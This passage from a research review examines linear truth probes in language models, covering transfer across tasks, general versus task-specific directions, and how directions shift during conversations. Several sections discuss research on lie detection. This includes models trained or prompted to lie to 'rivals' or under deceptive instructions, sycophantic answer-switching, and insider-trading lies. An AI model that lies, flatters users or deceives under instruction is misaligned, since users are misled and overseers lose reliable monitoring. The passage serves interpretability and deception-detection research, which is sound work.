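All the probes so far classify every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether such a statement is true. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on affirmative and negated statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified statements about nonexistent things as true or false.

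Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained three separate probes, one each to distinguish true, false and invented statements from all the others. Their method uses the activations of every token in the statement and learns which tokens help with the classification, whereas most truth probes use only the last token. It transferred better to other topics than the alternatives they tried.

They reasoned that if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the "true" and "false" directions should have a cosine of about −1. The measured cosines were less negative, and least negative for their own method. They also calculated the effective rank of the pair, which measures how many dimensions the two directions occupy. It is 1 for exact opposites and 2 for directions at right angles, and it averaged 1.93 for their method and 1.73 for a standard classifier. They concluded that models do not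 represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the cosine, because each probe also has to separate its class from the invented statements. Suppose that true statements centre on (1, 0), false ones on (−1, 0) and invented ones on (0, 3), with equally many of each. Truth and falsehood are then perfect opposites along the first axis. The difference of means between the true statements and all the rest is

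(1, 0) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −1.5)

The direction for the false statements is (−1.5, −1.5), and its cosine with the direction for the true statements is 0. Moving the invented statements to (0, 1) changes that cosine to −0.8, even though the true and false statements haven't moved. With only two classes, the cosine is always −1, because "true minus false" is the opposite of "false minus true".

The experiment suggests that statements about unknown things don't lie on the line between true and false, so a projection halfway along a truth direction need not mean that the model is unsure. It is less clear what the extra dimension represents. The invented statements all contain made-up names, so a direction for unfamiliar words could separate them from the true and false ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also say that their stand-ins for missing knowledge need further validation.

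They also tested whether the directions affect the models' output. They shifted the activation just before the word that completes a statement and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than of a random word. On their standardized scale, the effect was 0.44 for their "true" direction, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for the difference of means. The large gap between TTPD and the difference of means is hard to reconcile with the similar outputs that Bao and colleagues saw on BoolQ, though steering a model and classifying its activations are different tests.

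### Cones of directions

Yu and colleagues challenge the idea of a single truth direction more directly. They switched nearly all of the larger models' answers using random mixtures of five orthogonal vectors. They call the set of all such mixtures with no negative weights a concept cone. When searching for the vectors, they also penalized changes in the models' replies to unrelated instructions.

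When Yu and colleagues let the models answer freely, an intervention sometimes produced "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions probably don't just promote the English word "Yes". A general tendency to agree could still explain this as well as truth does. A similar search for a sentiment cone failed, so the method doesn't find a cone for every concept.

Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the difference-of-means direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine between 0.12 and 0.23 with that direction, and the remaining vectors had cosines smaller than 0.00000001 in absolute value. The search procedure almost certainly forced the remaining vectors to be at right angles to the difference of means. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.017, and values more than a million times smaller don't arise by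 chance. Yu and colleagues read the results as confirmation that the difference of means captures only one facet of truth, but the near-zero cosines aren't evidence about how the model represents truth.

The first vector is more informative. Its cosine similarity with the difference of means is low, though well above chance, yet both vectors can switch the model's answers. Two research groups that each looked for one effective direction in the same model could therefore report directions with a cosine of 0.2 and wrongly conclude that they had studied different concepts.

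Random mixtures are a less demanding test than they may seem. Yu and colleagues drew the weights uniformly, and two such mixtures of five orthogonal vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.75, so most of the directions they sampled were fairly similar and few lay near the edges of the cone. Because the vectors are orthogonal and the weights are never negative, two directions in the same cone can't have a negative cosine. Directions from two settings could therefore belong to one cone if their cosine is 0, but not if it is clearly negative, as association can make it between plain and negated statements.

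## Does a truth direction carry over to other tasks and kinds of lying?

Statements about cities, translations and numbers are simple and uncontroversial, but chatbots mostly answer questions, summarize documents and solve problems, and they sometimes mislead their users. Research groups disagree about whether truth directions extend to these situations. Some argue that a model has one truth direction shared across many tasks, others that each kind of task has its own, and others that a model has general directions, task-specific ones and some in between.

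Moving from statements to tasks can also change what "true" refers to. Poulis and colleagues distinguish research on the truth of statements a model reads from research on the correctness of answers it writes. A model usually has the information it needs to reject a statement like "Paris is in Egypt", but it often lacks the information it would need to reject a wrong answer it has written.

Wording alone can't explain most of the transfer between sets of simple statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words of Marks and Tegmark's statements instead of a model's activations. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, the classifier was right about 50% of the time on negated statements about translations, while Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes reached 96% in LLaMA-2-13B and 99% in LLaMA-2-70B. The number comparisons are an exception. A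 classifier trained on the words of the "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned that true statements start with a large number. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe did little better, at 7%, while the 70-billion-parameter model's probe was right 55% of the time.

### One broadly shared direction

A linear probe separates the activations it labels true from those it labels false with a hyperplane, a flat boundary at right angles to the probe's direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single hyperplane could work for many tasks. They first trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each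 answer was correct gave 63% in both cases.

They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested them on the eight datasets from the other three: answering short factual questions from memory, summarizing, and completing a passage. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, logistic regression averaged 69% accuracy on these unseen tasks and difference of means averaged 70%. Asking the model gave 65%, and judging answers by the probability the model assigned to them gave 61%. In Mistral-7B, difference of means reached 77%, compared with 64% for the better of these two alternatives. In LLaMA-2-13B-chat, it beat the better alternative by only about one point.

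The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This supports Liu and colleagues' explanation for earlier failures, which is that a probe trained on one dataset learns features that are useful only there. Training on 41 datasets favours features they share, because a feature specific to one dataset doesn't help on most of the others. Liu and colleagues conclude that a universal truthfulness hyperplane may exist.

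They trained a separate probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, kept the heads that worked best for at least one training dataset, and joined the outputs of these heads into one long vector. Their final probe uses this vector, so it is not a direction in the residual stream at one layer. Probes on the residual stream were at least three points less accurate. The result shows that the model's activations contain information about correctness in a form that many tasks share, but this information may be spread over several layers.

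Liu and colleagues picked a wrong option at random for multiple-choice questions, but for many other datasets they asked GPT-4-turbo to write a convincing false answer. If these false answers share a style that the correct ones lack, a probe could also learn to recognize the style, which would weaken the results. The accuracy figures depend on the cut-off too, so 70% may understate how well the direction transfers.

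### A different direction for each task

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) gave four Mistral and Llama 3 models questions from ten datasets and trained probes to predict which of the models' own answers were right. The probes did much better when they used the last token of the answer itself instead of the last token of the sentence. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the answer's last token is the end of "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, using the answer's last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

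Most of these probes seemed to transfer to other datasets, with an AUROC above 0.5. Orgad and colleagues compared them with a simple measure of the model's confidence, based on the scores it gave to the tokens of its answer. The probes rarely did better than this measure on datasets they weren't trained on. The exceptions were mostly datasets that require skills similar to those in the training data. For example, probes transferred among sets of factual questions and among sets that test common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness.

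They scored transfer generously, counting an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8 because a probe that ranks answers backwards still carries information about them. This makes it more striking that the probes did no better than confidence. The transfer is therefore no evidence that the probes had learned anything beyond confidence. They may still have done so, because a probe and a confidence measure can get the same score while using different information.

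The most direct argument against a shared direction comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used seven datasets:

- TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general factual questions.
- SQuAD tests reading comprehension.
- BioASQ contains questions about biology.
- SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K contains harder ones that take several steps.

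The models answered the questions, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on activations from the end of each answer. The main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the researchers found similar patterns at an earlier layer and in a Phi and a Llama model.

Probes transferred well among the three sets of factual questions, but not between those sets and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes, which transferred well to each other, had a cosine above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer quality was 0.59.

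Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These probes were as accurate as the ordinary ones, and the researchers could see which of the 3,584 coordinates each one used. The overlap in coordinates was less than 15% for most pairs of tasks, but more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

If the tasks shared a truth direction, training a probe on several of them might find it. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. They then trained a separate probe on each of the six tasks and used the seventh task's labels to find the weighted sum of these probes that worked best on it. This sum also did worse than the seventh task's own probe, so the best direction for a task does not lie in the space spanned by the other six tasks'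 directions. A more complex classifier, which could send each activation to one of 16 small neural networks, did no better than the linear probe.

### A spectrum of directions

Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are partly right. According to their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some truth directions that work in almost every domain, some that work in a few and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of these, so it may transfer poorly even if a general direction exists.

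They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five types of truth:

| Type | True or accepted | False or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle is a polygon with three sides. | A triangle is a polygon with four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
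| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | An incorrect verdict |

A Gemini model generated the first four types, with about 1,200 statements each, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. They made the false statements in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name, so that no single cue would identify them. They presented each statement as the chatbot's reply to a request for a fact and averaged the activations over the reply.

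The first of Ying and colleagues' two new lying datasets concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. They asked the model multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question, adding a biography of the user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, and an answer the user stated. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the reply as a lie. In the honest examples, the user stated the model's original answer, and the model kept it. An honest and a dishonest example therefore share the same question and biography. The model changed its answer only 8.5% of the time.

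In the expectation-inverted dataset, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled false statements as honest and true ones as lies. This separates being literally true from meeting the user's expectations, which usually go together.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, such as concealing insider trading. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

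In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the truth types, so it ranked false statements above true ones about 72% of the time. This is expected if the probe relies partly on literal truth, because its training labels taught it to give true statements low scores. On the inverted dataset, a probe that followed only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed only the user's expectations would have one near 1. The truth probes' 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction to be dishonest seems to change more than the meaning of the labels.

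Changing the topic of a lie is a much easier test than changing the kind of lie. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject, such as history, had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about two other subjects. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognize it. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that truth probes for medical question answering largely still worked when the register (the style of language) changed, but that negation and a change of corpus caused failures.

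A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists even for lies that the individual probes fail on.

### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues adapted a procedure called iterative nullspace projection to separate general directions from specific ones. They trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from every activation, and trained a new probe on what was left. Repeating this gave several directions at right angles to one another. The first five were accurate across all domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading.

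After deleting these directions, they looked for directions shared by smaller groups of domains and deleted those too. The paper's counts of the deleted directions range from 14 to 22. Finally, they trained a probe on each domain separately. Most of these directions still classified their own domain well but were close to chance on the others. A probe trained on a single dataset without these deletions would not reveal such directions, because the more general ones dominate it.

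Ying and colleagues also used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) to find directions shared by only some domains. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can recover a given set of labels. They erased one truth type at a time and retrained probes on the rest. The new probes remained almost perfect on their own domains, but some stopped transferring to particular domains while still working on others. This suggests that the transfer did not all depend on one shared direction, because erasing that direction would have stopped all of it.

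The researchers fitted a simple model to these results. It treats the activation space as a set of parts, each shared by a different group of domains, and assumes that a probe transfers between two domains to the extent that they share parts. In the fit, the largest parts were shared by groups of three to six domains, rather than belonging to all domains or to single ones.

The erasure experiments are good evidence that many separate directions can predict the labels, but weaker evidence that all of these directions represent truth. A direction that works on only one dataset could instead reflect an accidental feature of that dataset, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the statements written by Gemini may contain such features.

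### Steering with general and specific directions

Steering can help show whether the model uses these directions. Ying and colleagues applied their procedure to Llama-3.1-8B and obtained 14 specific directions and one general direction. They paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then shifted the activations at layer 15 by a fixed amount along one direction and measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong). A positive change means the shift made the correct answer more likely relative to the wrong one.

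The average change was +0.05 for the specific directions and −0.07 for the general one. These effects are small, since a change of +0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e^0.05, or about 1.05, and −0.07 multiplies it by about 0.93. The effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence but did not turn wrong answers into right ones.

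The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes features of factual truth with features of sycophancy, which don't help with factual questions. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A test on sycophantic answers might therefore have favoured different directions.

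They also suggest a more basic explanation, that the general direction might be a sum of specific ones and only the specific ones affect the output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always go together.

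These results seem very different from those of Marks and Tegmark, whose directions from statements about cities closed most of the gap between the model's answers to true and false translations. The experiments differ in ways that could matter. Marks and Tegmark intervened at the end of the statement, in a prompt that asked the model to judge whether it was true, and got their strongest results with difference of means. Ying and colleagues steered the model while it recalled a fact, using directions from trained probes. Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions that classify best are not the ones that steer best, so the small effects Ying and colleagues saw may be partly due to how the directions were extracted.

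### Truth, correctness and honesty

Some of the disagreement is about what the probes should detect. Azizian and colleagues took their title from Marks and Tegmark's paper, but they labelled whether generated answers were correct, which Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded from their notion of truth.

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answers are correct may rely on different cues in different tasks. Suppose a model names the wrong author for an obscure novel because it never learned the right one. Its activations may show that the title is unfamiliar, though not that the answer is false, and a probe can use that unfamiliarity to predict a mistake. In an arithmetic problem, the best predictor of a mistake might be the number of steps. These cues have little in common, so correctness probes could be nearly orthogonal across tasks even if the model has a single direction for the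 truth of statements it can evaluate.

A model can answer wrongly even when its activations contain information about the right answer. Orgad and colleagues had a model answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose among the answers. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the model's usual answer.

Difficulty also varies more in some studies than in others. Poulis and colleagues point out that Ying and colleagues changed the type of truth while keeping the difficulty similar. The datasets of Azizian and colleagues range from trivia to multi-step problems, and transfer to multi-step problems fails even within arithmetic. Some failures that seem to come from a change of subject may therefore come from a change in difficulty.

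The meaning of the labels also matters for sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) disputes the idea that sycophancy and factual falsehood have little in common inside a model. The paper compares prompts in which a user proposes a wrong answer with prompts in which the user proposes the right one. The difference-of-means direction between them had a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.73 with a direction for false statements, depending on the model. Probes trained on the users' claims and tested on factual statements had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

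These probes learned to detect whether the user was wrong rather than whether the model agreed with the error. They were applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. Their transfer is unsurprising, because detecting a user's false claim is similar to detecting a false statement. Ying and colleagues found low transfer, but their labels depended on the model's reply, so the two results are compatible. A model could represent the user's error along a familiar truth direction and its own decision to agree along another.

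| Study | What the labels distinguish | Where the activations come from |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Correct and incorrect answers, mostly supplied by the researchers | Last token, selected attention heads in several layers |
| Orgad and colleagues | Right and wrong answers by the model | The key words of the answer, best layer for each dataset |
| Azizian and colleagues | Right and wrong answers by the model | End of the answer, mainly the last layer |
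| Ying and colleagues | True and false statements, or honest and dishonest replies | Average over the reply, a middle layer |
| Pandey | Right and wrong claims by the user | End of the prompt, a late layer |

### How much the method contributes

Azizian and colleagues use the word "orthogonal" in their title, which overstates their results. They describe cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, but in 3,584 dimensions a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would be far above chance. Their probes are also logistic regression weights, which can have a low cosine even if the model represents truth identically in both tasks. Ying and colleagues attribute the modest correlation of 0.59 between cosine and transfer to the use of the ordinary cosine, since the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer almost perfectly in their own data.

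The sparse probes' disjoint coordinates are similarly weak evidence that the probes read different features. If two coordinates carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to make a probe keep only one, and small differences between datasets can determine which. Two sparse probes may therefore read the same feature from different coordinates. The overlap in coordinates between probes trained on two halves of one dataset would be a useful baseline.

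Pandey attributes the low transfer between truth and sycophancy to the choice of method, but the difference in labels is a more likely reason why his probes succeeded where others failed. He reports that the weights of trained probes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.1, and argues that such probes fit features peculiar to one task, while difference of means retains only what the tasks share. But difference of means also retains any feature that correlates with the label in one task, and the probes that transferred in his experiments were also trained with logistic regression, so the method can't explain the difference in results.

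His cosines also need a stricter baseline than chance, because the cosine was often substantial even when he shuffled the labels and extracted the directions again. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5% of the shuffled cosines were above 0.38, and the real cosine was 0.44. The margin was larger in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 5% were above 0.49 and the real cosine was 0.73.

### Does failed transfer rule out a common direction?

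A probe can fail in a new setting because more than one concept fit its training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are therefore always the same with allies and always different with rivals, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either one.

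Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked the secret values almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer. The prescribed answer equals the secret value for allies and its opposite for rivals, so no weighted sum of the answer and the speaker's identity gives the right value in all four cases. The second probe must therefore have used something else in the activations.

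In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A probe's performance in the original setting is therefore weak evidence of which of several possible directions it has found. The game is much simpler than the lies that Ying and colleagues studied, and since the prompt states the secret value, the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. Still, the results show that failed transfer, even with an AUROC close to 0, doesn't prove that the two settings lack a common direction.

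Successful joint training also doesn't show that the tasks share a direction. Suppose seven tasks have truth directions at right angles to one another, and the true and false answers in each task differ only along that task's direction. Suppose also that the gap between their centres is six times the spread within each class, and that this spread is the same along all seven directions. A probe for one task then has an AUROC of almost exactly 1.

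The sum of the seven directions picks up the full gap in every task, but also noise from seven directions instead of one, so the spread is √7 times as large. The gap is then 6/√7 ≈ 2.3 times the spread, for an AUROC of 0.95. This single direction therefore works well on all seven tasks, even though the tasks share nothing.

Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did only slightly worse than probes trained on each dataset separately, and that adding the separate probes together worked about as well. They argue that the directions must be nearly orthogonal, because adding overlapping directions would have caused interference. But the result also fits aligned directions, since directions that point the same way reinforce each other when added and only opposed ones cancel. Ying and colleagues got a similar result from joint training and interpreted it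 as evidence for a general direction.

Ying and colleagues found several general directions at right angles to each other, but this doesn't show whether the tasks share a direction. If each task has several directions of its own, adding one from each task gives one general direction, and adding a different one from each gives a second.

Testing a probe on a task left out of training is more informative. In the example with seven tasks, the sum of six directions would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the seventh task. By this standard, the transfer among the five truth types is strong evidence that they share something, because each probe was trained on only one of them. The evidence for a general direction that also covers sycophancy is weaker, because the joint probe was trained on sycophantic lies.

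Liu and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues both tested probes on tasks left out of training, and their results differ less than their conclusions do. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on a seventh, where the probes accepted on average 52% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones. That would be 59% accuracy if right and wrong answers were equally common. Liu and colleagues reported 69% to 70% for LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Both figures are above chance and well below what a probe trained on the target task can achieve. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets instead of six and mostly used answers supplied by the researchers, and either difference could explain their higher accuracy.

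## Does a truth direction keep its meaning as the conversation or the training changes?

When a probe fails on a new task, the new examples usually differ from the old ones in many ways at once. A conversation allows a tighter comparison, because researchers can ask the same model the same question before and after the conversation and measure both activations along the same direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model.

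The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, so that "Yes" and "No" were right equally often. Some questions were generic, covering basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Others were about the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The researchers put each question at the end of the conversation, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. This let them examine both answers, including the one the model would not have given. They found the direction by fitting a logistic regression on the generic questions.

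To summarize the results, Lampinen and colleagues calculate a margin score, the sum over all questions of

φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the correct answer to question q and a⁻ the incorrect one. If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, because the probe now ranks the answers backwards. A conversation that lowers both scores by 4 leaves the margin at 5, so the margin ignores any shift that affects both answers equally.

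### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first used a short prompt in which the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, and in one the model replies that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. They then asked generic science questions that they had not used for training. The margin shrank after the announcement and was negative after the examples. A direction for ethics, extracted from questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Both results recurred in Qwen3 14B.

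The simplest explanation is that the direction tracked the answer the model was expected to give. Without a conversation, the expected answer is also the factual one, so the regression's original training data could not distinguish them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the regression on generic questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt. A direction that tracked the expected answer would misclassify the opposite-day examples, so the refit favours one that tracks the factual answer. They used this more robust direction for the rest of their probing experiments.

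However, the refit rules out only one alternative explanation. On opposite day, the speaker gives false answers as part of a game, without believing them, so a direction for "what the speaker believes" would pass this test as easily as one for "what is true".

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues next used two longer conversations. One is a previously published exchange about whether a chatbot is conscious. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as if it had.

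The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same through both conversations. The margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative, even with the refitted direction. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
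| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

This is a problem for lie detection because, after the chakras conversation, the model answered every question about chakras wrong, and the probe tended to score those wrong answers as the factual ones.

The generic questions are an important control because a frozen probe can fail for mundane reasons, such as a change in the prompt's wording. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and applied them to the same statements with a question about correctness added. In some layers, performance on plain and negated statements about cities fell sharply. If the long conversations had merely disturbed the activations in this way, the probe should also have done worse on the generic questions, and its output on them would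 have reversed if the conversation had flipped the whole direction.

The reversal appeared in nearly all the layers where the researchers could reliably read factuality, so the choice of layer doesn't explain it. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, was even less reliable. After a conversation, its probes often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

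The consciousness result has its own weakness, because the researchers had to count one answer to "Do you experience qualia?" as factual. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous. They also tested only a handful of conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions.

The effect of steering could also reverse. For this experiment, Lampinen and colleagues extracted a different direction, from the token just before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "Yes". Without a preceding conversation, adding it made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, its effects were similar before and after the conversation. Someone who had checked the intervention only in that long conversation would have wrongly concluded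 that it was safe in others. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the direction from the main results, which the researchers read only after the answer was in place.

### Did the direction ever track factuality?

These reversals may mean that the direction only coincided with truth in short prompts and never represented it. The first opposite-day result supports this for the original direction. Other work has found probes that track some property of the answer other than its truth.

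Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a factual question was correct, then froze it and continued the conversation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose for 79 of 80 distinct questions when the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it. If the probe measured truth, its score should rise after the switch but not after the repetition. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer's persistence. The pattern also held on questions the probe had not been trained on, and results from Llama-3-8B supported it once the answers had been shortened, but it did not hold in four other models. The result is therefore more a warning about this one probe than a general finding.

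In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements correctly, to judge them incorrectly, or simply to judge them. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97% of plain statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B largely ignored the deceptive instruction, and its accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

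Long and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B three different instructions, one of them deceptive, and trained a separate probe for each to predict the instructed answer from the model's activations. The probes succeeded under all three instructions, from which they infer that the models keep their factual signal and that later layers change the output. But under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. The results are therefore equally compatible with a truth signal that stays the same and one that flips. Applying one frozen probe under all three instructions would have been more informative.

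Long and colleagues also analyzed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. In Llama, the average features under honest and deceptive instructions differed most between layers 10 and 16, while those under honest and neutral instructions stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Some individual features were active almost exclusively under one instruction. But the deceptive prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", and features for those words or for the instruction itself would also produce a difference. The researchers did not intervene on the features to test what they do.

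There is less reason to think that Lampinen and colleagues' refitted direction never tracked factuality, because they fitted it to follow the facts on opposite day, and it continued to separate right from wrong answers to generic questions during the long conversations. It could still represent something narrower than truth, such as what the current speaker accepts.

### A role or a changed assessment?

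Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model takes on a role and its representations adapt to it. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. If the model had lastingly changed what it treats as true, the margin should not have reversed with every message.

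A single exchange could also undo part of the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a user message telling the model that it has been undergoing evaluation and asking it to review its replies, followed by a scripted response in which the model criticizes them. The margin for questions about chakras moved well back towards the correct answers, though it did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, though the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

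Stories changed the margin much less than conversations did. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed it, and a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test changed it somewhat more. Another model, Gemini 2.5, wrote both stories. The researchers presented each one as Gemma's reply to a user who had asked for a story, so it was clear that the text was fiction.

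The reversal was similar whether Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's side of the consciousness conversation or the conversation was replayed to it. The researchers consider this consistent with role-play. We would also expect this result if the model treats earlier text as evidence, whoever wrote it.

A test of explicit role-play fits less well. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They measured its activations on false statements that were widely believed at the time, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. When the prompt described the character in detail, the model identified itself as the character every time, but truth probes showed these statements moving only slightly towards the true side. The character still had some effect, because false statements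 it would have believed scored higher, relative to their starting points, than false statements it would have rejected.

The two studies differ in ways that might explain the conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and read the activation at the end of a statement in the user's message. Lampinen and colleagues read it at the "Yes" or "No" of the model's reply, where the activation may also reflect whether that answer suits the role. Position alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's turn. A character description is also a different kind of context from a long conversation in which the model has apparently already made the claims.

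The remaining explanation is that the conversation changed the model's assessment of the claims. A truth direction should have some sensitivity to context, because a sentence like "The children are wet" has no truth value until something establishes which children are meant. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put such sentences after a premise, such as a description of four children playing in water, and found that truth probes generally responded to the premise. When they shifted the premise's activation along the truth direction, the later sentence's position along that direction also changed. The direction therefore seems to help carry information from one sentence to the next. But the probes also reacted to unrelated premises and to random characters, which should have had no effect.

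If the model takes the claims in the conversation as premises, this mechanism could produce Lampinen and colleagues' reversals without role-play. The weaker effect of stories is also consistent with this mechanism, because a story gives no reason to accept its contents as fact. The swings in the argument are harder to explain this way, since both sides' claims remain in the context throughout. The evidence favours role-play for the argument but is less decisive for the other conversations.

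Under any of these readings, the facts could still be present in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained their logistic probes only on generic questions, so another direction might still separate right from wrong answers about chakras after the conversation. Similarly, Jayabahu's allies-only probe ranked a value backwards, but a probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered it.

### Words that change meaning during reasoning

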